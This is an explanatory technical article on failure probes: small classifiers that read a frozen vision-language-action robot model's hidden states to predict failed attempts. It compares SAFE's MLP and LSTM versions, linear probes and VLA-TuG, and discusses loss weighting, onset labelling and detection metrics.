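# Failure probes on the hidden states of vision-language-action models

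## Background: robot policies, rollouts and probes

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints into robot movements. A failure probe is a much smaller network that reads the VLA's internal activations while the robot works and outputs a failure score, which is higher when the attempt is more likely to fail. Researchers train the probe on past attempts labelled as successes or failures, without changing the VLA. When the score is high enough, the robot can stop, back up or call for human help.

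A VLA needs such an alarm because it accepts many instructions, including ones nobody has tried before, and outputs movements whether or not it can do the task.

### What a VLA takes in and puts out

Engineers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations until it outputs actions. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the result as a policy π(A | o), where o is the current observation (images, instruction and joint state) and A = [a₁, …, a_H] is an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions. The robot executes the first few actions, then the model receives a new observation and outputs a new chunk. Predicting several actions together keeps the motion consistent and slows the build-up of small errors. Most VLAs use only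 the current observation, so a probe that depends on what happened ten seconds ago has to store that history itself.

VLAs differ in how they produce the numbers in A, and two families matter for failure probes. The first outputs actions as tokens, the units a language model uses for text. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs one action per call, made of seven numbers: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range of each number into 256 bins and represents each bin with one of the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The model outputs the seven tokens of an action one after another, and produces about six actions per second on one consumer graphics card.

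Binning works badly for fast, fine movements, because at a high control rate each action barely differs from the one before. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *FAST* with a toy curve-fitting task. As they raised the sampling rate, the trained model got worse until it just copied its first action. *FAST* instead compresses the whole chunk of actions before the model learns it. The method applies the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG, rounds the small coefficients to zero, and merges the rest into a short sequence of tokens whose length varies from chunk to chunk. π0-FAST is the VLA that uses this scheme.

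The second family generates the whole chunk at once as continuous values, by a method called flow matching. For π0, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and added an "action expert", a separate set of 300 million weights that draws on the larger model's activations at every layer. The chunk begins as random noise, and the network repeatedly applies the update

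A ← A + δ · v(A, o),

where v is a learned velocity: the direction in which a noisy chunk has to move to become a plausible one. Ten updates with δ = 0.1 turn the noise into 50 actions. π0.5, its successor, works the same way but first writes a short subtask in words. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 splits the work between a slow vision-language model and a fast flow-matching module that receives its features.

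A token model assigns a probability to every token, and low probabilities might warn of failure. Flow-matching models don't produce these probabilities, but both types of model have internal activations, so the same kind of probe can work on both.

### One rollout, from instruction to time limit

A rollout is one complete attempt at one task. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) gave a real Franka robot arm 13 tasks. One was "pick up the marker and place it in the cup", with a limit of 400 timesteps. If the VLA predicts ten actions per call and the robot executes five before the next call, the VLA runs at most 80 times in that rollout. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports this setting for a variant of π0.5.

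On each call, an image encoder converts the camera images into a sequence of vectors, one per image patch, and the words of the instruction become further vectors in the same sequence. A transformer, the type of network all these models use, then updates the vectors layer by layer, mixing information between positions. The last layer produces one vector per action token in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, and one per future action at each noise-removal step in π0. A final projection converts these vectors into token probabilities in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, or into the velocity v in π0.

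Gu and colleagues read the vectors just before that projection. With 50 actions and 10 updates, π0 produces 500 of these vectors per call, so they average them or pick some out to get a single vector eₜ, the hidden state, or embedding, at step t. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead read the vision-language part of the network, at layer 18 in π0.5 and layer 16 in GR00T N1.7.

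Suppose the gripper misses the marker and the arm moves to the cup empty. In simulation, Gu and colleagues recorded both OpenVLA and a reproduction of π0 missing a grasp and continuing to the placing motion. The VLA keeps producing chunks until the experimenter stops the robot at step 400 and records y = 1 for failure (y = 0 would mean success). This rollout label covers the whole attempt, so marking when the mistake happened, called the failure onset, requires a separate annotation. The rollout therefore yields up to 80 hidden states but only one binary label.

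### Benchmarks, and how often VLAs fail

Many of the rollouts come from two simulated benchmarks. One is LIBERO-10, also known as LIBERO-Long, which has ten long tasks for a simulated Franka arm. Gu and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per task, in which OpenVLA succeeded 53.7% of the time, π0-FAST 60.2% and π0 85.2%. The simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds or when it reaches the time limit. Failed rollouts are therefore always the longest, so a detector that only counted timesteps would look perfect unless the evaluation corrected for rollout length.

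SimplerEnv copies two real robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, closely enough that results in simulation track results on the hardware. Gu and colleagues used four tasks on each robot, with 100 rollouts per task, and their reproduction of π0 succeeded on 40% to 88% of rollouts, depending on the task. These rollouts all run to their full length. Success rates commonly differ between tasks, so knowing the task alone helps predict the outcome. For example, *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports large differences for OpenVLA between tasks of the same LIBERO suite.

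Newer models score nearly 100% on the standard version of LIBERO. Kadam and Parsa list scores of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a retuned OpenVLA, and 98.6% for SimVLA, which has only half a billion parameters. They also review tests showing that these scores are a poor guide to performance once the scene changes. When object positions shifted slightly, success fell from above 90% to zero for OpenVLA and π0, while π0.5 kept 38% on one suite. In another test, changing the camera angle or starting pose reduced success from about 95% to under 30%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the type of change. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), X-VLA succeeded in every trial under one type of scene change and in none under several others.

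Some current models perform better under such alterations. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites a published average success rate of 85.7% for π0.5 across one full set of them, which still leaves about one failure in seven. Model size also affects success. In *VLA Handover* (2026), a large VLA on a server completed 93.2% of LIBERO-Long rollouts, while the small VLA that fits on the robot completed 35%.

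The lowest success rates come from physical robots on difficult tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies on 18 real tasks, with ten trials each. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its trials. Expert human operators succeeded in all of theirs using the same types of arm, so the hardware was capable of the tasks. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, so the 12.8% doesn't indicate how well π0.5 would do at a simple one, such as moving a cup across a table. Still, VLAs in 2026 fail often outside their training conditions, so a monitor has many failures to detect.

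### Why read a frozen model

A probe is a small classifier that takes another network's activations as input while that network's weights stay fixed, or "frozen". The classifier can be very simple because the large model already handles perception. The probes of Gu and colleagues have one or two layers and train in under a minute.

A more obvious monitor than a probe is a second vision-language model that watches the camera feed and judges whether the task is going well. Duan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model for this purpose. Another option is to sample several action chunks from the VLA at each step and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Both methods take time that a moving robot may not have. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten samples instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.52 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.21, whereas their probe added less than a millisecond, under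 1% of the VLA's computing time. They report no timing for a second vision-language model, but judge that querying a large one adds significant overhead.

Speed is the clearest argument for a probe, but a probe has two restrictions that a video-based model does not. It needs access to activations, which the owner of a closed model may not grant, and it is specific to one set of weights. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for the two robots in SimplerEnv because the two versions of π0 have different internal feature spaces.

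The method also rests on the hypothesis that a VLA's hidden states differ between attempts that are going well and attempts that are not. Ordinary imitation learning trains a VLA to reproduce demonstrated actions, with no signal about whether its own attempts succeed, so it does not require the hidden states to differ in this way.

Research on language models gave some reason to expect that a VLA's hidden states would contain information about failure. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), whom Gu and colleagues cite as a forerunner, trained a classifier on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Later work extended the idea to made-up answers. Kossen and colleagues (2024), for example, trained probes on hidden states to estimate how much a model's answers to the same question would vary in meaning, without having to generate repeated answers. VLAs inherit their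 architecture, and usually most of their weights, from models of this kind.

Robotics had its own failure detectors, which were of two types. One type learns what successful executions look like and flags any departure from them. The other learns from labelled successes and failures (e.g. Gokmen et al., 2023; Farid et al., 2022). According to Gu and colleagues, nearly all of these systems used a separate detector for each task and tested it only on that task. This was reasonable while each robot policy performed only one task.

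Training a separate failure detector for each task is not reasonable with a VLA, because nobody can collect failed rollouts for every instruction a user might type. Flagging anything unfamiliar as a failure doesn't work either, since a new instruction is unfamiliar by definition and the robot may still carry it out. The two methods that did best in an earlier comparison on single-task policies both overfitted to the training tasks when Gu and colleagues applied them across many tasks. A generalist policy needs one detector that works on all tasks, including tasks absent from the detector's training data. *SAFE* was the first probe built for VLAs with that aim.

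To test for this, researchers divide the tasks into seen and unseen ones. On LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues drew three of the ten tasks at random and kept all of their rollouts for testing. They used 60% of the rollouts from the other seven tasks to train the probe and 40% to test it on seen tasks. On SimplerEnv, they held out one task in four for each robot. "Unseen" means only that the probe was not trained on the task. The VLAs in the LIBERO experiments had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the policy was already familiar with the held-out tasks. This is an easier test than one with tasks that are new to both the probe and the policy.

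### Measuring a detector

An alarm can sound at any point in a rollout, so Gu and colleagues grade each rollout by its highest failure score. Suppose four failed rollouts have peak scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five successful ones have peak scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one. Four failures and five successes make 20 pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five successes, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The failure therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 80%. Guessing would give 50%. ROC-AUC measures the whole ranking, so it can be computed without choosing an alarm threshold.

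A working robot does need a threshold for raising an alarm. At a threshold of 0.55, three of the four failures raise an alarm (a true-positive rate of 75%), and so does one of the five successes (a false-positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only two of the failures. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of successes that raise no alarm, is (75 + 80) / 2 = 77.5% at the lower threshold and (50 + 100) / 2 = 75% at the higher one.

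Plain accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. A detector that never predicts failure would be correct on 85.2% of π0's LIBERO-10 rollouts, because π0 succeeds that often, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

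## How a failure probe is built

Later failure probes copy, simplify or extend the design of *SAFE* (Gu et al., NeurIPS 2025). Gu and colleagues built two versions of the network that turns hidden states into a failure score. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each hidden state separately, and the other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained the two with different loss functions, so the scores mean different things.

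### Reducing the activations to one vector

For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, Gu and colleagues tried using the first generated token's vector, the last token's vector, and the average over all generated tokens as the probe's input. The first token's vector depends only on the observation, while later vectors also depend on the action tokens already generated.

π0's vectors form a grid of chunk positions and noise-removal steps. The grid shrinks along each direction separately, for example by averaging over the 50 chunk positions and then keeping only the final noise-removal step. At early steps the chunk is still mostly noise, and at the final one it is nearly finished. For π0, Gu and colleagues also tried joining the first and last vectors end to end, which keeps both but makes the input longer.

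They used grid search to choose among these options and to set the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights. The grids ranged from 12 combinations on the real robot, where they always used the average, to 192 for π0 in SimplerEnv. They kept the combination with the highest ROC-AUC on test rollouts from the seen tasks. The published seen-task results come from those same rollouts, so they are somewhat optimistic. The unseen tasks were not used to choose the combination.

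### The MLP version: a running total

The MLP, written g, has two layers with 256 hidden units and turns each hidden state into a single number. A sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, giving an output pₖ = σ(g(eₖ)) at step k. The failure score is the running total of these outputs:

sₜ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ.

It can never exceed t, the number of steps so far. The loss for one rollout with label y is

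L = y · Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − y) · Σₜ sₜ.

For a failed rollout (y = 1) only the left-hand sum remains, and training pushes every score up towards its maximum. For a successful one (y = 0) only the right-hand sum remains, and training pushes every score down towards zero. Here is the calculation for a rollout of three steps with outputs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Step | Output | Score sₜ | Loss if the rollout failed (t − sₜ) | Loss if it succeeded (sₜ) |
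| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Total | | | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The loss is higher if the rollout failed, even though the outputs rose to 0.9 by the end. This is because each output enters its own score and every later one. In a rollout of T steps, the output at step k therefore counts T − k + 1 times:

Σₜ sₜ = T · p₁ + (T − 1) · p₂ + … + 1 · p_T.

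In the example, 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the rollout failed, the low output at step 1 adds the most to the loss.

In a rollout of 80 calls, the first output counts 80 times as much as the last, and the first half has three quarters of the total weight. If the robot fails at a late grasp, most of the training signal comes from hidden states recorded before anything went wrong. This weighting helps if the starting scene already makes failure likely. It also favours any feature that predicts the outcome from the start, such as which task the robot is doing.

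The formula as printed also gives long rollouts extra weight, because the counts for a rollout of T calls add up to T(T + 1)/2. The total is 3,240 for 80 calls and 820 for 40, so on LIBERO a failure can count about four times as much as a success half its length.

The loss is also linear in each output, and this determines what the output can mean. Suppose that rollouts passing through a given hidden state fail with probability q. Up to a positive factor, the expected loss from an output p is

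q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

This is lowest at p = 1 if q is above one half, and at p = 0 if q is below it. For example, if seven in ten such rollouts fail, the best output is 1, not 0.7. A perfectly trained MLP would therefore output either 0 or 1 at each step, and the score would be the number of 1s so far. In practice, many outputs fall between 0 and 1 because the network is small and training penalizes large weights.

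Class weights change how likely failure must be before the MLP's best output is 1. Gu and colleagues weight failed and successful rollouts by the inverse of their frequency, so that the rarer outcome has as much influence as the common one. If a fraction r of the training rollouts failed, the weights are proportional to 1/r for failures and 1/(1 − r) for successes, and the best output is 1 whenever q, the chance of failure at that step, is greater than r. π0 fails 14.8% of the time on LIBERO-10, so the MLP should output 1 at any step where the chance of failure is above 14.8%. The score then counts the steps at which failure looked more likely than average.

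A running total of the probe's outputs can only rise, even if the robot drops an object and then picks it up again. In two successful real-robot rollouts that Gu and colleagues show, the total levelled off once the task was complete. But a constant output of 0.3 would make the total climb steadily, so a high total may just mean that a lot of time has passed. Gu and colleagues therefore use an alarm threshold that changes over the rollout, and on LIBERO they compare all rollouts of a task at the same step.

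### The LSTM version: a probability, distorted

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps a memory vector, here of 256 numbers, and updates it at every step:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × nₜ.

The multiplication is element by element. The LSTM computes the new content, nₜ, from the current hidden state and its own previous output. The vector fₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and iₜ sets how much new content to add. The values in both lie between 0 and 1. The network learns to compute all three vectors. A linear layer and a sigmoid then produce a score sₜ between 0 and 1.

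Gu and colleagues train this version with binary cross-entropy, summed over all steps:

L = −Σₜ [y · log sₜ + (1 − y) · log(1 − sₜ)].

The paper prints the formula without its minus sign. This must be a misprint, because minimising the printed version would push the scores of failed rollouts towards 0. If the LSTM's scores were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss would be 1.61 + 0.51 + 0.11 = 2.23 for a failed rollout and 0.22 + 0.92 + 2.30 = 3.44 for a successful one. The largest term comes from the score of 0.9 at the end of the successful rollout. Cross-entropy gives every step of a rollout the same weight, whereas the MLP's loss penalises early mistakes most.

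Its best score is a probability. If rollouts with a given history of hidden states fail with probability q, the expected loss at that step is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/s = (1 − q)/(1 − s),

and hence s = q. Without class weights, a perfectly trained LSTM would output the probability that the rollout eventually fails, given everything up to now. This differs from the probability that something has already gone wrong. A score of 0.6 before the arm has moved would be correct if 60% of rollouts that start this way end in failure. The reason is that both losses apply the rollout label to every step, including the steps before the mistake. Some later probes label only part of a failed rollout.

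With inverse-frequency weights, the best score is no longer q but

s = (q/r) / (q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r)).

With r = 0.148 again, a rollout with the average 14.8% chance of failure gets a score of 0.5, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.85. A user who read the score as a probability would greatly overestimate the chance of failure. The distortion doesn't change the order of the scores, so it does not in itself affect ROC-AUC, and anyone who knows r can reverse it.

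### Size and cost

OpenVLA's last-layer vectors have 4,096 numbers each. With inputs of that size, the MLP has about one million weights and the LSTM about 4.5 million. Both networks are far smaller than OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, but they are still large for the amount of training data. The LIBERO-10 training split has only 210 rollouts, each with one label. Gu and colleagues kept the networks shallow to limit overfitting and added an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

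Gu and colleagues treat a whole rollout as one data point and use batches of up to 512, so every update on LIBERO-10 uses the entire training set. Training for 1,000 passes over the data takes under a minute on one A100 graphics card. They have published the code and their real-robot rollouts, and later papers retrain both versions as baselines.

In one such retraining, Podolinsky and colleagues measured 0.034 milliseconds per step for the MLP and 0.066 for the LSTM on an RTX 4090, while one call to GR00T took 54 milliseconds. Copying the activations out of the VLA can take longer than scoring them. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) found that copying added 0.56 milliseconds per decision to OpenVLA, which needs roughly 180 milliseconds to generate an action. Both delays are too small to affect the choice between an MLP and an LSTM.

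### More outputs: VLA-TuG

VLA-TuG, the probe of Podolinsky and colleagues, keeps the LSTM but changes its inputs and outputs. It reads vision-language layers, where the vectors still correspond to image patches and words. It averages these vectors separately for the external camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, because a single average would mix the instruction with the far more numerous image patches. It then joins the three averages, of 2,048 numbers each, into one input of 6,144 numbers.

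A single-layer LSTM with 256 units processes these inputs, and three small MLPs, called heads, read its state. Each head has one hidden layer of 64 units:

- The score head outputs the failure score.
- The mode head outputs probabilities for ten failure modes, such as a missed grasp, the wrong object or no progress.
- The text head outputs 64 numbers, which training pulls towards an embedding of a short phrase describing what the robot is doing, for example "reaching for mug".

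The text embeddings come from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common vector space. CLIP runs only during training. The loss is the sum of three equally weighted terms, one per head. The score head's term is a class-weighted cross-entropy that leaves out all steps of a failed rollout after the failure onset. The whole probe has 6.6 million weights and trained in 6.8 seconds, compared with 43.5 seconds for the LSTM version of *SAFE* on the same data.

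The additional heads could improve the failure score, because all three heads shape the same LSTM state during training. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this by removing them and measuring the early true-positive rate, averaged over false-positive rates up to 40%. Across five simulated settings, each with seen and unseen tasks, the probe with only a score head did better in seven of the ten comparisons. For instance, when the test tasks required a skill absent from training, it reached 43.6%, against 39.0% for the full probe. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between data splits, so the additional heads probably don't harm detection, but there is no sign that they help.

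The mode head gives an operator information that a single score cannot, but it is not very reliable. Podolinsky and colleagues took 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a harder variant of LIBERO, and merged the rarest failure modes, leaving seven classes. On unseen tasks, the head picked the right class 25.5% of the time, averaged over classes, compared with 14.3% for always guessing the most common class. The right class was among its top three guesses 59.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for always guessing the three most common classes. On unseen real-robot tasks, its first guess was right 21.7% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance.

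Training the mode head, which classifies failures, together with the score head, which detects them, raised the mode head's accuracy by three to four points compared with a probe trained on modes alone. The text head changed that accuracy by less than one point on average. Learning to classify failures did not clearly improve detection.

### Fewer weights: linear probes

A linear probe has no hidden layer. Its score is

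s = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the hidden state after each of its numbers has been rescaled to a common range, w contains one weight per number, and b is a constant. This is ordinary logistic regression. It works only if a flat boundary in the space of activations roughly divides failures from successes.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, compared two ways of choosing w. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks and covered part of each image with a black rectangle, which cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded activations inside the feed-forward blocks of layers 8, 10 and 16 of the model's 32 layers. The simpler method averages the activations within each rollout, then sets w to the difference between the mean of the failed rollouts and the mean of the successful ones. Each new activation is scored by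 its projection onto w. The other method is logistic regression, trained to identify the steps shortly before a logged mistake.

At layer 16, logistic regression reached a ROC-AUC of 97.2% over the steps of failed rollouts, and the difference of means reached 65.4%. The 97.2% is weak evidence of how the probe would perform on new rollouts, because fitting and evaluation used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may have been tested on near-copies of its training data. Mahato and Ren also applied both probes, without refitting, to rollouts with a shifted camera image, where logistic regression scored 68.9% and the difference of means scored 63.5%. The advantage of logistic regression shrank from 32 points to 5, which suggests that much of it was specific to the training conditions.

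These experiments don't show which layer is best to read either. Mahato and Ren's logistic regression scored 95.2% at layer 8 and 80.1% at layer 10, but they didn't test 29 other layers. Podolinsky and colleagues did not compare layers systematically, and *SAFE* uses only the last layer.

*FailPatch* (2026) uses a stricter design for its logistic probes. It keeps all action chunks from a rollout in the same data split, so no rollout contributes to both training and testing. Both classes also come from failed rollouts, with chunks before the failure onset labeled normal and chunks from the onset onwards labeled failure. The task therefore doesn't help distinguish the classes, but the elapsed time still does. With this design, a probe on the hidden states used to generate actions did better than a probe that took the predicted actions as a list of 1,600 numbers.

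The smallest of these probes, in *VLA-Scope*, has 53 inputs. Zhu and colleagues built it to predict failures of OpenVLA in altered scenes, for example with a moved camera or different lighting. Seven inputs encode the type of alteration, which a separate classifier predicts from the first image and instruction. Another 14 summarise the actions so far, such as the average size of each movement and how often the gripper command switched. For the remaining 32, Zhu and colleagues average the last-layer hidden states from step 10 up to the current step, then compress the average from 4,096 numbers to 32 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training vectors vary most.

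The compression does not use the outcome labels, so it could discard a direction that varies little but matters for failure. However, it leaves the classifier with only 54 numbers to learn. Every step from the tenth onwards is a training example labelled with the rollout's final outcome, so longer rollouts supply more examples. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues weight the examples so that each rollout has the same total influence.

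They retrained both versions of *SAFE* on the same 1,400 rollouts and tested each probe on tasks held out from its training. After 60 actions, the linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 85.0%, against 80.6% for the MLP and 74.1% for the LSTM. Part of the advantage comes from inputs that *SAFE* lacks. Without the action features, the linear probe scored 83.4%, but it still had the predicted type of alteration as an input, which scored 67.4% on its own. The comparison shows that a linear classifier with a few dozen well-chosen inputs can compete with networks that have millions of weights, but it doesn't show that a linear classifier is better than an MLP given the same information.

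*Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports a similar result for π0.5. In a test on 600 rollouts, a linear probe separated failures from successes about as well as both versions of *SAFE* and ran much faster. The extra speed matters little in practice when the VLA call takes hundreds of times longer than any of these probes.

A linear score is also easier to explain. Within a rollout, the change in w · x between two steps is a sum of separate contributions, one per input. Zhu and colleagues can therefore attribute a rise in the score to, for example, more frequent gripper switching. The 32 inputs compressed from the hidden states have no plain meaning individually, so only their combined contribution can be interpreted.

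### What recurrence adds

Most VLAs keep no history, so the hidden state can be almost the same whether the arm has just arrived above a cup or has hovered there for a while. A classifier without memory will give both cases nearly the same score, even though the hovering arm is probably stuck.

The running total in *SAFE*'s MLP version separates these two cases because the hovering arm has accumulated a higher score. But the total is the same whatever order the hidden states come in, so it cannot depend on whether the gripper opened before or after reaching the bowl.

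The running average in *VLA-Scope* also ignores order, but its score can fall again after a recovery. Zhu and colleagues found that averaging also made the score steadier, cutting the typical change between neighbouring steps from 3.52 to 0.70 percentage points. However, the score reacts more slowly, because by step 60 the newest hidden state makes up only 1/51 of the average.

An LSTM can in principle learn the order of events and quickly raise or lower its failure score. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested whether memory helps by training several networks with the same objective. An LSTM, a GRU (a simpler recurrent network) and a small transformer all clearly outperformed an MLP that scored each step separately. The LSTM and the GRU also beat the transformer.

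The LSTM's advantage over an MLP with a running total is less clear. In simulation, Gu and colleagues found that the two versions of *SAFE* scored within about a point of each other on average. When Podolinsky and colleagues retrained both and measured early detection, the LSTM did better in all six settings on seen tasks but in only three of six on unseen ones. In *VLA-Scope*, which tested only on held-out tasks, the LSTM scored more than six points below the MLP. The LSTM probably generalizes less well because it has over four times as many weights and can learn sequences typical of the training tasks, which don't help on new ones. But the two versions also use different loss functions, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of recurrence.

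## Which moments of a failed rollout count as failure

Both versions of *SAFE* copy the rollout label to every step, so a failed rollout counts as failure from its first frame. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the score should predict. Gu and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of task failure at step t, which could mean the likelihood that the rollout will end in failure or the likelihood that the robot is failing now. Papers on failure probes often mix these two targets, although their correct scores can differ widely.

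### Are the copied labels wrong?

Suppose a robot has to move a pot onto a stove. In one rollout, it grasps the pot well, carries it most of the way and then drops it. In another, the pot slips early, but the robot picks it up again and finishes the task. Suppose also that the robot goes on to fail 20% of the time after a good grasp, 50% after an early slip and 90% after a late drop.

| Moment | Copied rollout label | Failing now? | Chance of eventual failure |
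| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late drop: carrying the pot | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Late drop: after the drop | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Recovered slip: before the slip | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Recovered slip: pot out of the gripper | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recovered slip: pot back in the gripper | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, and Park and colleagues, in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, argue that copied labels are noisy because they teach the probe to treat normal behaviour as failure. They are right if the target is "failing now". The copied label wrongly marks failure while the robot carries the pot safely, and wrongly marks normal behaviour while the slipped pot is out of the gripper. Such errors would be common, since Park and colleagues put the average failure onset on LIBERO-10 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 48% of the way through π0's.

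They also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together. Under copied labels, steps from failed and successful rollouts overlapped heavily. When they relabelled the steps before each onset as successes, the two groups separated much more clearly. The plots show that failed rollouts look much like successful ones at first. This doesn't show that the copied labels are wrong for predicting the outcome, because while the two kinds of rollout look alike, the correct prediction is an intermediate probability.

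If the target is eventual failure, copied labels are correct on average. Of ten rollouts that reach a good grasp, two are labeled 1 and eight are labeled 0, so a probe that fits them outputs 0.2. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form. It grades the prediction sₜ at each step by the Brier score, which is the squared distance from the final outcome, (sₜ − y)², averaged over rollouts. Lower is better. The paper's predictions are of success instead of failure, which only swaps the labels. Like unweighted cross-entropy, the Brier score is lowest on average when sₜ equals the probability that rollouts with the same history fail.

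In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function is the reward it can expect from a given point onwards. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value function is the probability of success. The ideal failure score is then one minus the value function, a definition that does not use the failure onset.

Copied labels can also hurt a probe for eventual failure, because they are correct on average but have high variance. A label that is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.4, twice its mean. The 80 steps of a rollout all repeat the same label, so they don't average this variation away, and a training set may contain only 210 rollouts. The loss for *SAFE*'s MLP also puts most weight on the earliest steps, where the outcome is least certain. A probe with a million weights can easily memorise which starting scenes happened to end badly. More data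 would reduce the variance, but it would not help a probe that should detect "failing now".

The recovered slip also shows that the choice of target affects evaluation. An alarm while the pot is out of the gripper is correct if the target is "failing now", but it is a false alarm under the rollout label because the robot finishes the task. The better target depends on whether the operator wants to hear about every slip or only those the robot can't fix.

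### How annotators mark the onset

Labelling individual steps requires a failure onset, which published papers define differently. Gu and colleagues marked the moment when a human thinks failure happens or someone should intervene, and used these times only to judge how early the alarms came. Ma and colleagues went through each video frame by frame and marked the first clear deviation from the task, such as missing the object. Park and colleagues asked for the first irreversible mistake, or the point where the robot's behaviour is clearly unrecoverable and nothing is correcting it. Podolinsky and colleagues used the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent.

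These definitions can put the onset of failure at very different times. Suppose a robot misses a mug twice, grasps it on the third try and puts it on the wrong shelf. The onset is the first miss under Ma and colleagues' definition and the placement under the last two. Ma and colleagues also label every step after the onset in a failed rollout as failure, including the successful grasp in this example. They mark a recovery time and label the steps after it as normal only in rollouts that end in success.

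The onset of failure is hardest to place when the robot makes no single mistake. If the robot is stuck, Podolinsky and colleagues use the time at which a human operator would take over, which depends on the operator's patience. On LIBERO-10, with part of the camera view blocked in half of the rollouts, being stuck accounted for 24.5% of π0.5's failures and 30.2% of GR00T's. If the robot behaves sensibly but is too slow, they put the onset at the end of the rollout, so any alarm counts as early. Such slow rollouts made up at most 2.7% of failures in any of their datasets.

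Two of the four groups used a multimodal model to label when each failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues had Gemini watch the whole video and estimate the failure time, then watch a slowed clip around that time and choose a single frame. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and checked its labels on 76 failed rollouts. Four machine-learning researchers saw each video with the proposed onset marked, and they agreed with it in 90.7% of their ratings. But they could only accept or reject the proposed time, and the instructions allowed small offsets, so agreement would probably have been lower if they had marked the onset themselves.

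The annotated onset matters most for the early true-positive rate, the share of failed rollouts whose first alarm comes at or before the onset. This rate depends on the alarm threshold, so Podolinsky and colleagues average it over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%:

area = (1/0.4) ∫ TPR_early d(FPR).

The early-detection area is the average early true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%. The range stops at 40% because a detector with more false alarms would be impractical. A perfect detector scores 100%, and chance level is 20% rather than 50%. A random detector that raises an alarm on the first step of a share p of all rollouts has an early true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of p, and the average of p from 0 to 40% is 20%.

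An alarm one step after the onset counts the same as no alarm, so the metric could be sensitive to small annotation errors. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this by moving every onset two seconds later and rescoring the same alarms. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG gained 2.1 to 2.4 points and the LSTM version of *SAFE* gained 3.5 to 4.0, which did not change VLA-TuG's rank. STAC, a detector that measures disagreement between successive sampled action chunks, gained much more. Its area for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 rose from 36.4% to 53.2%, so many of its alarms must come just after the annotated onset. On the real robot, *SAFE*'s LSTM overtook VLA-TuG after a shift of only one second.

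### Predicting the next prediction

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues keep eventual failure as the target but change how the probe learns it. They use temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating value functions. Instead of comparing every score with the final outcome, it compares each score with the one that follows:

L = Σₜ (sₜ − s⁻ₜ₊₁)² + (s_T − y)²,

where the sum runs over all steps except the last. Only the last score, s_T, is compared with the rollout label y. The minus sign in s⁻ marks a score from an older copy of the probe, which stays fixed between periodic updates so that the probe isn't chasing a target that moves with every change to its weights.

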